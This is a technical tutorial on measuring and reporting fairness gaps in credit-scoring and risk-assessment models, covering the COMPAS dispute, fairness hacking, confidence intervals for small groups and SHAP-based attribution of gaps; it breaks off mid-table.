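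High XHack values also need careful interpretation, because the maximum depends on k and the total number of features, p. Every model has k features in its top k, so at least one feature must appear in the top k of a share k/p of the models or more. XHack therefore can't exceed 1 − k/p. For a lender with four features and k = 2, the limit is 0.5, so a value of 0.4 would be close to the worst possible. With 100 features, the same value would be unremarkable.

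### Tolerance, luck and disclosure

The reported range depends on the tolerance. If the second lender allowed half a percentage point instead of one, Model 1 would drop out and the range would start at 0.07. At 0.3 points, only Models 2 and 4 would remain, and Model 4 would have the larger gap. A lender can avoid suspicion by fixing the tolerance before it sees the gaps and by giving the range at two or three tolerances. It should also justify the tolerance by its own practice. For example, a firm that accepts a 2.5% decline before retraining has little basis for calling a 0.6-point difference unacceptable.

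The more serious difficulty is that the comparison depends on how hard the lender searched. A lender that trained only Model 4 would have no range to report and might look better than one that had searched honestly and found Model 1. It helps if the lender states how many candidate models it considered and uses a stopping rule like that of Hays and colleagues. An auditor with suitable data can also use a method like FaiRS to look for fairer models without relying on the lender's search.

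The fairest model may also owe its result to chance. Testing on fresh data will show whether it only looked fairer because of the particular validation data used. A lucky random seed, however, can produce a model that does treat new applicants more equally, and the model stays fixed once training ends. That advantage may vanish when the lender retrains, so each new version needs its own comparison.

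Disclosure has drawbacks, mainly for the organisation that discloses. In a US court, the sentence about Model 4 would give a plaintiff much of the evidence for the third step. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could itself increase a firm's legal risk. Rejected applicants might also learn that an equally accurate model would have approved them, and the lender would have to decide whether to reconsider their cases. These drawbacks make voluntary publication unlikely, but they are a poor reason to keep the comparison from a regulator, who can examine it in confidence.

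## Choosing and reporting a global fairness metric

Once a lender has chosen a model, someone has to measure its fairness. The result depends on the metric, the groups, the data, the decision threshold and how uncertainty is handled, so the lender can change it a great deal without changing the model.

No. 47, the boosted-tree model in the first lender's record, has test-data fairness gaps of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20 under the three metrics defined earlier. Under a fourth metric, predictive parity, it looks almost perfectly fair. A model satisfies predictive parity if its positive predictive value (PPV), here the share of approved people who repaid, is the same in every group. No. 47's PPV is 86.2% in group A (280 of 325) and 87.5% in group B (175 of 200), so the lender could truthfully report a gap of 0.01.

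### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about fairness metrics was between people who had chosen different metrics. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone who scored above 4 as flagged. A false positive here is a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend, which harms the defendant, whereas in the lending example it is a loan to someone who defaults.

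| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

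ProPublica objected to the error rates, while Northpointe, the developer, pointed to the last row. Both had correct figures, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could hardly have agreed. Northpointe had demonstrated predictive parity. COMPAS lacked what Chouldechova calls "error rate balance", meaning equal false positive and false negative rates. Later papers sometimes confuse the two properties. Deck and colleagues, in their mapping of the AI lifecycle, write that Northpointe tested for "equality of error rates" and give predictive parity as the technical term, which is close to the reverse of what happened.

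The conflict follows from counting. In a group of n people with base rate p, np people reoffend, and the tool flags np(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the n(1 − p) people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

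Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.60 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for both groups, with base rates of 0.51 and 0.39. The false positive rates must then be 0.45 and 0.28. The developer could lower the first rate to 0.28 and keep the PPVs equal, but only by letting the tool miss 60% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. If the developer instead gave both groups a false positive rate of 0.32 and a false negative rate of 0.37, the PPVs would be 0.67 and 0.56, so flagged people in the first group would be more likely to reoffend than those in the second. A tool that never flagged anyone wrongly could have equal PPVs and equal error rates, but no real tool comes close to that accuracy.

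The identity proves that some imbalance was unavoidable, but it does not prove that the imbalance had to be this large. In the comparison by Coston and colleagues described earlier, models that performed about as well as COMPAS had smaller differences in average predicted risk.

Chouldechova also worked out how the imbalance could affect sentences. If a court gives flagged defendants a longer sentence than the rest, then among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the extra time is one year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not. Chouldechova (2016), in an earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the difference in false positive rates persisted among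 people charged only with misdemeanours, including those with few prior offences.

The base rates are open to question. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so heavier policing of one group would raise that group's base rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error also inflated the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica relied on, but it did affect the PPV, which COMPAS's defenders relied on. Putting ProPublica's overall error rates into the identity gives a PPV of 0.61 at the inflated base rate and 0.52 at the corrected one.

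### Picking a metric and giving the reason

Demographic parity doesn't resolve the conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that when base rates differ between groups, demographic parity is incompatible with calibration and also with equal average scores for people who have the same outcome. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group. As noted earlier, even a model that predicted every outcome in the lender's data correctly would have a demographic parity difference of 0.20.

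A lender therefore has to decide which question matters most.

| Metric | Question it answers | Gap for no. 47 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | Do the groups get loans at the same rate? | 0.25 | Ignores who repays |
| Equal opportunity difference | Are people who would repay equally likely to get a loan? | 0.10 | Ignores defaulters, and needs reliable outcomes |
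| Equalized odds difference | Are both error rates the same? | 0.20 | Does not reveal which error caused the gap |
| Predictive parity difference | Are approved borrowers equally likely to repay? | 0.01 | Can be near zero while one group's good borrowers are refused more often |

Predictive parity mainly serves whoever relies on the prediction, here the lender. An applicant has more reason to care about being refused a loan she would have repaid, so the equal opportunity difference seems the better main metric for this lender, provided the lender reports the others too.

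Calibration alone would be a poor global fairness metric, although it is a standard check on risk scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes loan applicants whose default rates vary by postcode but not by race within a postcode. A lender could score them by postcode alone and ignore everything it knows about them as individuals. The scores would be calibrated, yet the lender would refuse loans to creditworthy Black applicants in postcodes with many defaults.

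The choice of threshold also needs to be justified. Critics said that ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low and suggested 7. Chouldechova found that the error rates remained unequal at the higher cutoff. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as flags, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, up from about twice as likely. If the lender approves only people with a repayment probability above 0.83, it should report the gap at that threshold, because a gap measured at 0.50 is a poor guide to the effects of its policy.

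### One model, 28 evaluations

Even with the metric and threshold settled, the choice of groups and data leaves a lot of room. Simson and colleagues took all 61,440 models from their study of design choices and evaluated each one in 28 ways without changing the model or its predictions. They varied three things:

- whether to compare every racial group separately, or the largest group with everyone else combined;
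- whether to keep small groups in the test data if the team had dropped them from the training data;
- which of seven populations to test on, such as everyone, citizens only, or residents of Los Angeles.

For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest equalized odds differences were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. Simson and colleagues call it "fairness hacking" when someone exploits this freedom to make a model look fair.

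One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.64 on the full test data with every racial group separate, and 0.02 with the minority groups combined. Dropping the two smallest groups, which together made up 0.33% of the data, cut the 0.64 gap to about a third of its size.

So in this model, roughly half of the gap depended on one person in every 300. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, or four people in a test set of 40,000. Suppose two of those four had public health insurance, which is what the models were predicting. The group's true positive rate could then only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Even if the model had a 60% chance of correctly identifying each publicly insured person, whatever their group, the difference between this group's rate and the others' would average 0.29 by chance. The metric takes the largest difference between any two groups, so one such group can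 determine the result. Testing on a single city makes small groups even smaller.

Tiny groups don't fully explain the result, because a gap of about a third remained without them. Combining the minority groups removed nearly all of the remaining gap, but combining groups can also hide real differences. If a model finds 70% of insured people in the majority, 50% in one minority and 90% in another of the same size, the combined minorities also come to 70% and the gap disappears. The figure of 94.51% is therefore strong evidence that people can manipulate this metric, but much weaker evidence about how differently the models treat large groups. The dataset also has some very rare racial categories, which make the metric far easier to manipulate than it would be for a lender comparing two groups of 500.

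### How precise is the gap?

A gap measured on a sample is an estimate, and the smaller group usually limits its precision. Suppose a model approves 80% of 1,000 repayers in one group and 70% of 50 repayers in another. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.70 × 0.30/50) = √(0.00016 + 0.0042) ≈ 0.066

The 95% confidence interval, about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −0.03 to 0.23. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The small group contributes 96% of the variance, so collecting ten times as many people from the large group would barely narrow the interval. Narrowing it to 0.05 either side would take about 430 repayers from the small group.

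This interval includes zero, but it doesn't show that the model is fair, because the data are also consistent with a gap of 0.20. In the COMPAS data, by contrast, the difference in false positive rates was 0.21, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.25, so sampling error can't explain it.

Many audits compare the estimate with a fixed limit, such as 0.10, whatever the size of the group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test that adapts to the group's size. The test counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If each of the four counts is at least 30, it uses a standard interval like the one above. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the counts and draws many plausible values of the gap. In the example above, the small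 group has 15 rejected repayers, so the Bayesian method would apply. It gives an interval of about −0.01 to 0.24, which leads to the same conclusion.

Ferrara and colleagues tried both approaches on 20 random splits each of the COMPAS and census income data. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in about half the splits, while their test gave the same result in all 20. For one large group in the census data, the gap was within the limit even though it was too large to be due to chance.

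Their test is less suited to a company that wants to claim its model is fair. It assumes there is no gap unless the data provide enough evidence of one, so a company with little data on a group will usually pass. The company should instead have to show that the whole interval for the gap lies within a limit it is prepared to defend. With an interval reaching 0.23, it could not claim a gap below 0.10.

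### Small groups and intersecting groups

The problem gets worse when an audit combines attributes, for example to examine Black women over 45. This can reveal unfairness that doesn't show up for women or for Black people overall, but the groups shrink quickly. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, gives the variance of a group's average as σ²/n, so a group a quarter of the size has twice the standard error.

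If a group is too small, no result can be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues calculated the limits for a test at the 5% significance level. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, at least six members of a group of ten must be rejected before the test detects a disadvantage. If it rejects 90%, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. An auditor who tests many groups should also expect false alarms. The COMPAS data have six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 combinations. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average, even if the model treated everyone alike.

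Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common ways of summarising many groups in one number overstate the disparity on average, because random errors push the groups' measured rates apart. If the true positive rate were 0.80 in every group and each group had 50 repayers, the difference between the highest and lowest measured rates, which is what Fairlearn reports, would average about 0.06 with two groups, 0.13 with five and 0.17 with ten. An audit that adds more groups will therefore tend to find a larger gap even if the underlying rates are equal.

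Bootstrapping does not correct this upward bias. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and recalculates the metric, and the spread of the results gives an interval. Each resample adds more random error, so the interval centres on a value that is too high. Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance between groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so an analyst can subtract that mean. Their "double-corrected" version also subtracts the error that the bootstrap adds. On census income data, the uncorrected measures indicated significant disparities, but the double-corrected variance did not. A variance is harder to interpret than a difference between two approval rates and doesn't identify who is worse off, so it makes most sense as a check beside a table of the groups' own rates.

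Newer tools have begun to include some of this. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, attaches an interval to every metric and lets the user set a minimum group size and the number of attributes to combine. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples, and combines Bayesian modelling with mathematical bounds to get valid intervals. A minimum group size is sensible, but it can remove some people from the audit entirely. A report should list the excluded groups and their sizes, and state that they could not be assessed.

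### The smallest gap out of many

Choosing the model with the smallest estimated gap biases that estimate downward. Suppose a lender trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 0.10, and that the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen model will appear to have a gap of about 0.10 − 1.87 × 0.03 = 0.044 on average. On fresh data, its estimated gap will average 0.10.

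Searching is still worthwhile if the models really differ. If the true gaps average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winning model will have a measured gap of 0.03 but a true gap of about 0.08. The lender would report this modest improvement as a large one unless it re-tested the model on fresh data.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the term "discrimination hacking" for choosing a model based on a favourable fairness result that won't hold up elsewhere, whether or not anyone means to deceive. They trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using Fairlearn to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this on ten random splits. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.08% compared with 9% to 11% for the others. On one split, however, its gap was 6.74%, the smallest of the four. A company that reported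 only this split could present logistic regression as the fairest type of model, even though it was the least fair on average.

Changing the population can have a similar effect. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69% to 30.63% when a model trained on Boston's urban county was tested on a more rural area nearby. Both experiments are small demonstrations, and the paper doesn't estimate how often companies do this in practice.

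US courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is statistically significant and not an accident of measurement. Black, Gillis and Hall's main argument is that a company claiming its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny. The US guidance they reviewed, from 2022 and 2023, called for robust performance but largely left out robust measurement of fairness. They recommend repeated splits and confidence intervals, a record of every analysis, and a testing plan registered in advance. They also suggest that regulators test models on data the company has never seen, and replace that data regularly so that companies can't fit their models to it.

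### When group membership is missing

All these calculations assume that the lender knows who belongs to which group, but often it doesn't. The most common shortcut is to drop people who leave the question about group membership blank. This is also the hardest shortcut to defend, because those people may differ from the ones who answer.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-supplied early warning systems, kept people of unknown gender as a separate category. There were only 42 of them in the test data, so it reported their intervals in full. Two of the automatic correction methods it examined identified the group to help by its size rather than its results, so a small "unknown" category could receive the correction meant for a disadvantaged group.

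A lender can calculate limits on how much the missing answers could change the main result, which a separate category doesn't show. Suppose the test data contained 60 more repayers of unknown ethnicity, and the model approved 30 of them. If all 30 approved repayers belonged to group A and all 30 rejected repayers to group B, the true positive rates would be 310/380 and 175/280, a gap of 0.19. In the opposite case, they would be 280/380 and 205/280, a gap of less than 0.01. With 9% of the answers missing, the estimate of 0.10 becomes a range from 0.00 to 0.19, before allowing for sampling error.

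Some organisations instead estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. If one in ten people in each estimated group belongs to the other, and the mistakes are random, a true gap of 0.10 will appear as 0.08. Mistakes that depend on postcode are worse because postcode may also affect who gets a loan, so the measured gap could be too large or too small.

### A reporting block

The lender can manage most of these problems by writing down its evaluation choices before it sees any results and publishing the other figures alongside its headline one. Ferrara and colleagues likewise urge auditors to report every metric they tested, since anyone can pick the most flattering one. The report for no. 47 could look like this. The differences are group A minus group B, so a reader can see which group each one favours.

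| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and threshold | No. 47, boosted trees. Approves at a predicted repayment probability of 0.50 or more, for both groups |
| Main metric | Equal opportunity difference (the difference in approval rates among people who repaid) |
| Reason | The most serious harm to applicants is refusing a loan they would have repaid |
| Result | 0.10 (group A 0.80, group B 0.70). 95% interval 0.03 to 0.17 |
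| Group sizes | A: 500 people, 350 of whom repaid. B: 500 people, 250 of whom repaid |
| Missing ethnicity | None in the test data |
| Approval rates | Difference 0.25, interval 0.19 to 0.31 |
| False positive rates | Difference 0.20, interval 0.12 to 0.28. The equalized odds difference is therefore also 0.20 |
| Positive predictive values | Difference −0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 78.5% |
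| Data | 1,000 past loans, used for one test after the choice of model. No outcomes for rejected applicants |
| Selection | Most accurate of 60 candidates on validation data. Nobody used group scores to choose it |
| Fixed in advance | Metric, groups, threshold, test data and treatment of missing answers, in a plan dated 18 March. First look at group scores: 20 March |
| Not assessed | Sex, age, and combinations of these with ethnicity |

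## Joining the fairness metric to the explanations

The lender's report on no. 47 shows how large the gap between groups A and B is, but not which inputs produce it. A SHAP chart shows how much each input moves the predictions, but it doesn't compare the groups. A tool can show both and also divide the gap among the inputs.

An explanation can't replace the metric, although some researchers have used one that way. The critical survey by Deck and colleagues cites a 2021 method that judges a classifier's fairness by using LIME to check its reliance on sensitive features. A small example shows why this test fails.

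### A zero for sex and a gap of 0.32

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.6 × income + 0.4 × postcode score

where both inputs run from 0 to 1. Sex is not an input. Men average 0.7 for income and 0.8 for postcode, and women average 0.5 and 0.3. (Men and women don't really live in such different places, but the figures keep the arithmetic simple.) The average score is 0.74 for men and 0.42 for women.

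| Input | Weight | Men's average minus women's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Postcode score | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Sex | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.32 |

An auditor who checked only the attribution to sex would find that it was zero and might pass the model. A low attribution to the protected attribute is therefore not enough to show that groups fare equally.

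A zero attribution to sex isn't necessary for closing the average gap either. If the lender adds 0.32 to every woman's score, the gap disappears, but sex becomes an influential input. With equal numbers of men and women, SHAP would attribute −0.16 to sex for every man and +0.16 for every woman. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, note that many methods for correcting unfairness use the protected attribute deliberately, so a zero attribution might be a reason to worry.

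In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when sex changed. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two versions made the same prediction for more than 98% of people. The network had shifted to relying on marital status and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife".

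### Dividing the gap among the features

The table above works for a linear score, but the same approach extends to any model. SHAP's base value and feature contributions add up to the output, f(x) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ(x). Averaging this over each group and subtracting gives

E[f(X) | A] − E[f(X) | B] = Σᵢ ( E[φᵢ(X) | A] − E[φᵢ(X) | B] )

The base value is the same for everyone, so it cancels. Each term on the right is one feature's share of the gap.

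*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in SHAP's documentation, tries this on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. In the simulation, sex is unrelated to who actually defaults, so any sizeable gap must come from an error the author introduced. When the simulated records understate women's incomes, the model predicts a higher risk for women, and the split correctly assigns the gap to reported income.

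In another run, the records omit some of the women's defaults and understate their job histories. These errors work in opposite directions, so the overall gap is too small to measure, but the split shows two sizeable shares that cancel out. Some women still receive worse scores than they should.

The split does not explain why a feature differs between groups. If women in the simulation really earned less, the chart would look the same as it does when the records understate their incomes. The lender would need better records if the incomes were understated, but would have to decide how to treat the difference if it were real.

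Errors in the recorded outcomes are harder to locate. When the records omitted some of the women's defaults, no gap appeared until the model received a feature correlated with sex, a score for purchases of an invented "brand X". The split then assigned the gap to brand X, although nothing was wrong with that feature. Adding sex as an input moved all of brand X's share to sex and left job history's share unchanged. A lender can also train a second model with the protected attribute, purely for diagnosis. The result will be less clear than in the simulation, because in real records sex may also be a proxy for genuine differences that the other features miss.

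Begley and colleagues get the same split with a different calculation. They multiply each person's predicted probability by 1/P(A) for members of group A, or by −1/P(B) for members of group B, and calculate Shapley values for the result. The multiplier stays fixed while the calculation varies the features, so the average for each feature is again the group difference in its SHAP values. They point out that nobody can hide unfairness by moving credit from one feature to another, because the shares must still add up to the metric. That protection comes from the metric itself, so a tool that showed only the metric would also provide it.

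**Correlated features.** To calculate these shares, the software combines some of an applicant's features with features from randomly chosen people. Some of the resulting records are unrealistic, such as a very low income in a postcode where everyone is rich. The model's behaviour on these records affects the shares but not the total. A "conditional" version draws the missing features from people who resemble the applicant. Begley and colleagues consider this more natural, but it can give a nonzero share to features that the model doesn't use. In the example, knowing only that an applicant is a man raises the expected score from 0.58 to 0.74, so a conditional analysis that included sex would give sex a share of the 0.32. A tool should state which version it used, because the share for sex may be zero in only one of them.

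### Decisions and error rates

The SHAP article divides a gap in log-odds, and Begley and colleagues divide a gap in predicted probabilities, but applicants receive decisions. Suppose the approval threshold is 0.5. If everyone in one group scores 0.70, the lender approves them all. If half of another group scores 0.95 and half scores 0.45, the average is also 0.70, but the lender approves only half. There is then no gap in average scores to divide, even though the demographic parity difference is 0.50.

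The remedy is to explain the decision, d(x), which is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The shares then add up to the demographic parity difference, though only for that threshold. They can also be less stable than shares of the score, because a small change in income can flip the decision only near the threshold. Begley and colleagues avoid thresholds by calculating the gap for a model that approves each person with a probability equal to their score. The lender doesn't decide that way, so this would be the wrong figure for no. 47.

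Error rates need only a change in who is averaged. Among people who repaid, each feature's share is

E[φᵢ | A, Y = 1] − E[φᵢ | B, Y = 1]

and the shares of the decision add up to the equal opportunity difference, with its sign. Averaging over defaulters instead gives the difference in false positive rates. For the equalized odds difference, a tool should divide both and mark which one sets the value.

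Predictive parity doesn't fit this scheme because it compares the repayment rates of approved people. The decision is 1 for all of them, so the shares would add up to zero however large the gap in repayment rates was.

### Joint effects and causes

When two features matter only in combination, Shapley values divide the effect between them. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, report such joint effects separately. They divide the variance of each group's decisions among the features and their combinations, much as functional ANOVA does with design choices. A yes-or-no decision with approval rate p has variance p(1 − p), so they divide each part by 1 − p to make the parts sum to the group's approval rate. They then subtract one group's parts from the other's and call the results fairness influence functions.

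Their example is an invented decision tree that uses fitness and income to decide who is eligible for health insurance. Elderly applicants tend to be less fit but have higher incomes. A second version of the tree lowers the income that less fit applicants need to qualify.

| | Original tree | Adjusted tree |
|---|---|---|
| Young people approved | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| Elderly people approved | 16.5% | 70.6% |
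| Influence of fitness | 0.355 | 0.322 |
| Influence of income | 0.098 | −0.388 |
| Joint influence | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Sum of influences | 0.51 | 0.00 |

The original tree's gap is 0.53, so the influences account for nearly all of it. In the adjusted tree, fitness still favours the young, but income now offsets that advantage.

These influences are easy to misread because they describe variation within each group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have the same income distribution, but everyone in A lives in one postcode and everyone in B lives in another. The lender approves the top 60% of incomes in A's postcode and the top 40% in B's. Only income varies within each group, so this method would assign the whole 0.20 gap in approval rates to income. SHAP would assign it all to postcode if it used applicants from both groups as its comparison. SHAP's result is more useful here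 because the lender could close the gap by treating the postcodes alike.

Ghosh and colleagues also argue that combining many local SHAP explanations approximates the gap poorly. This criticism is fair for tools that explain the score or estimate Shapley values roughly, but it doesn't apply to exact Shapley values of the decision, which add up to the gap by construction.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, ask a causal question, which is whether removing the protected attribute has itself turned another feature into a proxy. They imagine loan clerks who set interest rates by the rule

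rate = base − salary − race

where race is a positive number for white applicants and a negative one for others. The clerks ignore postcode. Salary has no correlation with race, but the wealth of a postcode has a correlation of r. A model trained on these decisions without race learns

rate = base − salary − r × postcode

If r is 0.5, a one-unit rise in the postcode's wealth lowers the rate by half a point, even though no clerk ever lowered a rate because of the postcode's wealth. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination. They distinguish it from direct discrimination, in which changing the protected attribute alone changes the decision.

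Their remedy is to train the model with race and then average its output over the racial mix of the population. Every applicant receives the same race term, and postcode keeps its weight of zero. In one set of simulations, this produced a smaller gap between groups than leaving race out of training. The method needs no assumption about why race and postcode are correlated, but it assumes that the features and race directly affect the decision and that no unmeasured factor confounds the relationship. It does not remove gaps that arise through features such as salary. The law determines whether the lender may use those features, and if discrimination has lowered some people's salaries, the lender would have to correct the salary figures first.

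The same reasoning helps explain the 0.20 of the gap in the lender's score that comes from postcode. Suppose the lender retrains the score with sex as an input, for analysis only, and the weight on postcode falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of the gap arose because postcode was acting as a proxy for sex. When two inputs are closely correlated, their weights can vary a lot from sample to sample, so the lender should repeat the comparison before relying on it.

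### Equal results by unequal reasoning

A model can also have no gap in average scores and still treat the groups differently. The lender that adds 0.32 to every woman's score gives men and women equal averages, but a woman scores 0.32 higher than a man with the same income and postcode.

Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, propose a measure of this, which they shorten to EDiff. For each of n people, they change only the protected attribute, compute a new explanation and add up the absolute changes in all the attributions:

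EDiff = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ | φᵢ(xₖ, a = 0) − φᵢ(xₖ, a = 1) |

They compare two models that predict whether law students will pass the bar exam at the first attempt. Both had almost no demographic parity difference between men and women (0.0003 and 0.0027). The first had an EDiff of 0.43, while the second, which they had trained to keep EDiff low, had one of 0.03. The first model penalised men directly, which offset their advantage on other features. These were the worst and best models from a single trial, so they illustrate the measure but do not show how common the problem is.

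Wider tests on nine datasets suggest that the problem is not rare. Germino and colleagues ranked nine methods by EDiff. Two standard methods for reducing group gaps had average ranks of 7.0 and 7.5, worse than an ordinary network's 6.1. A network trained for EDiff alone ranked first on EDiff but last on F1 score, so a model that predicts badly can easily have a low EDiff.

EDiff has a blind spot that matters for lending. If the protected attribute isn't an input, changing it has no effect on the model, and EDiff is zero. Applied to the two versions of the lender's score, EDiff and the metric give opposite verdicts:

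| | Gap in average score | EDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Sex not used | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.32 added for women | 0 | 0.32 |

A lender could therefore get a perfect EDiff by deleting the protected attribute and leaving the proxies in. A high value also doesn't prove that a model is unfair. In the earlier college admissions example, taking group membership into account may be the fairer choice. EDiff is useful for showing that a model has closed a gap by treating similar people differently, so that someone can decide whether this is acceptable.

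The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* offers a definition that covers proxies. Among people who match on every task-relevant feature, explanations should have the same distribution in each group. The relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies. The lender's original score passes if postcode counts as relevant, but fails if postcode counts as a proxy, because men and women with the same income tend to have different postcodes and so receive different explanations. Someone must therefore decide how to classify postcode before applying the definition.

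Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, compare the quality of explanations instead of their content. They reason that a good explanation identifies a feature the model needs, so they remove the feature that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much accuracy drops. They then compare the groups' average drops among the best-explained people. On German credit data, a reweighting method cut the demographic parity difference from 39.8 to 20.5 percentage points, while the gap in explanation quality rose from 8.9 to 16.7.

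This is weak evidence that fixing outcomes harms reasoning. The 8.9 had a standard deviation of 9.0 over five runs and came from a neural network, whereas the reweighted model was a logistic regression. On reoffending data, another correction method cut the demographic parity difference from 6.1 to 2.0 points and left the quality gap at 2.1. Zhao and colleagues treat unequal quality as a sign of a biased model, but the explanation method could equally be the cause.

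Explanations can also be made to mislead. The 2026 survey sketches a proof of its claim that methods which can only query a model cannot certify the model's fairness. The sketch relies on the auditor's test inputs differing from those the model receives in use, so it doesn't rule out measuring the gap in the lender's actual decisions. The survey's introduction says that Anders and colleagues proved an impossibility result in 2020, but a later section says that their work contains specific constructions and not a universal theorem. The general claim is therefore best attributed to the survey itself.

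### When a simplified explanation changes the gap

LIME and similar methods approximate the model with a simpler one, which may not have the same fairness gap. Dai and colleagues built a model that approves members of a minority group, 27% of the population, when a feature exceeds 6, and everyone else when it exceeds 5. LIME's boundary was close to 5 for everyone, so its explanations were roughly right for the majority and wrong for the minority. They say that an explanation preserves group fairness if the fairness metric has nearly the same value for the explanation's predictions as for the model's.

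Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, show what determines the discrepancy. Write m(x) for the model's decision, s(x) for the simplified explanation's prediction, and e(x) = s(x) − m(x) for the error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

gap of s = gap of m + (average e in A − average e in B)

A simplified version of a model can understate the gap between two groups if its errors go in opposite directions for each group. No. 47 approves 65% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose a simplified version disagrees with it for 10% of each group, rejecting people in A whom the model approves and approving people in B whom it rejects. It would approve 55% of A and 50% of B, so the gap would appear to be 0.05 instead of 0.25. Comparing rates of agreement would not reveal the problem, because the simplified version agrees with the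 model for 90% of people in each group.

An explanation's agreement with the model, known as fidelity, often differs between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and two global methods on four datasets. The table shows the average difference in LIME's fidelity between groups, in percentage points.

| Prediction and groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
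| Passing the bar exam, by race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The gaps for logistic regression are small, as expected when a linear method explains a linear model. In the bar exam data, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the overall average. The paper's headline figure of 7% for gaps between groups is much lower because it uses AUC, which measures how well LIME reproduces the model's ranking of people rather than its decisions. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

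SHAP had no such gaps when it used every feature, because its contributions add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer features, as many tools do to keep charts readable. They also tried training the simplified explanations on balanced data, which helped in some cases and made one much worse. In a simulation, larger fidelity gaps led to less equal decisions. No people took part, so it is unclear how much real users would be affected.

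The 2026 survey attributes a related finding to Begley and colleagues, that explanations were less reliable for minority patients. Their paper doesn't report this, and its experiments used census and reoffending data. The hate-speech study described earlier found that even a high-fidelity explanation may fail to reveal bias.

### A combined display for no. 47

A display could show the lender how much each of the four features contributes to the gaps in its report. The figures below are invented, but their totals match the test data. The figures explain decisions at the 0.50 threshold, and each gap is group A minus group B. The last two columns show how much more each feature raises approval for repayers than for defaulters within a group, which indicates how useful the feature is for lending. Begley and colleagues similarly show each feature's contribution to accuracy next to its contribution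 to the gap.

| Feature | Gap among repayers (main metric) | Gap among defaulters | Gap among everyone | Usefulness in A | Usefulness in B |
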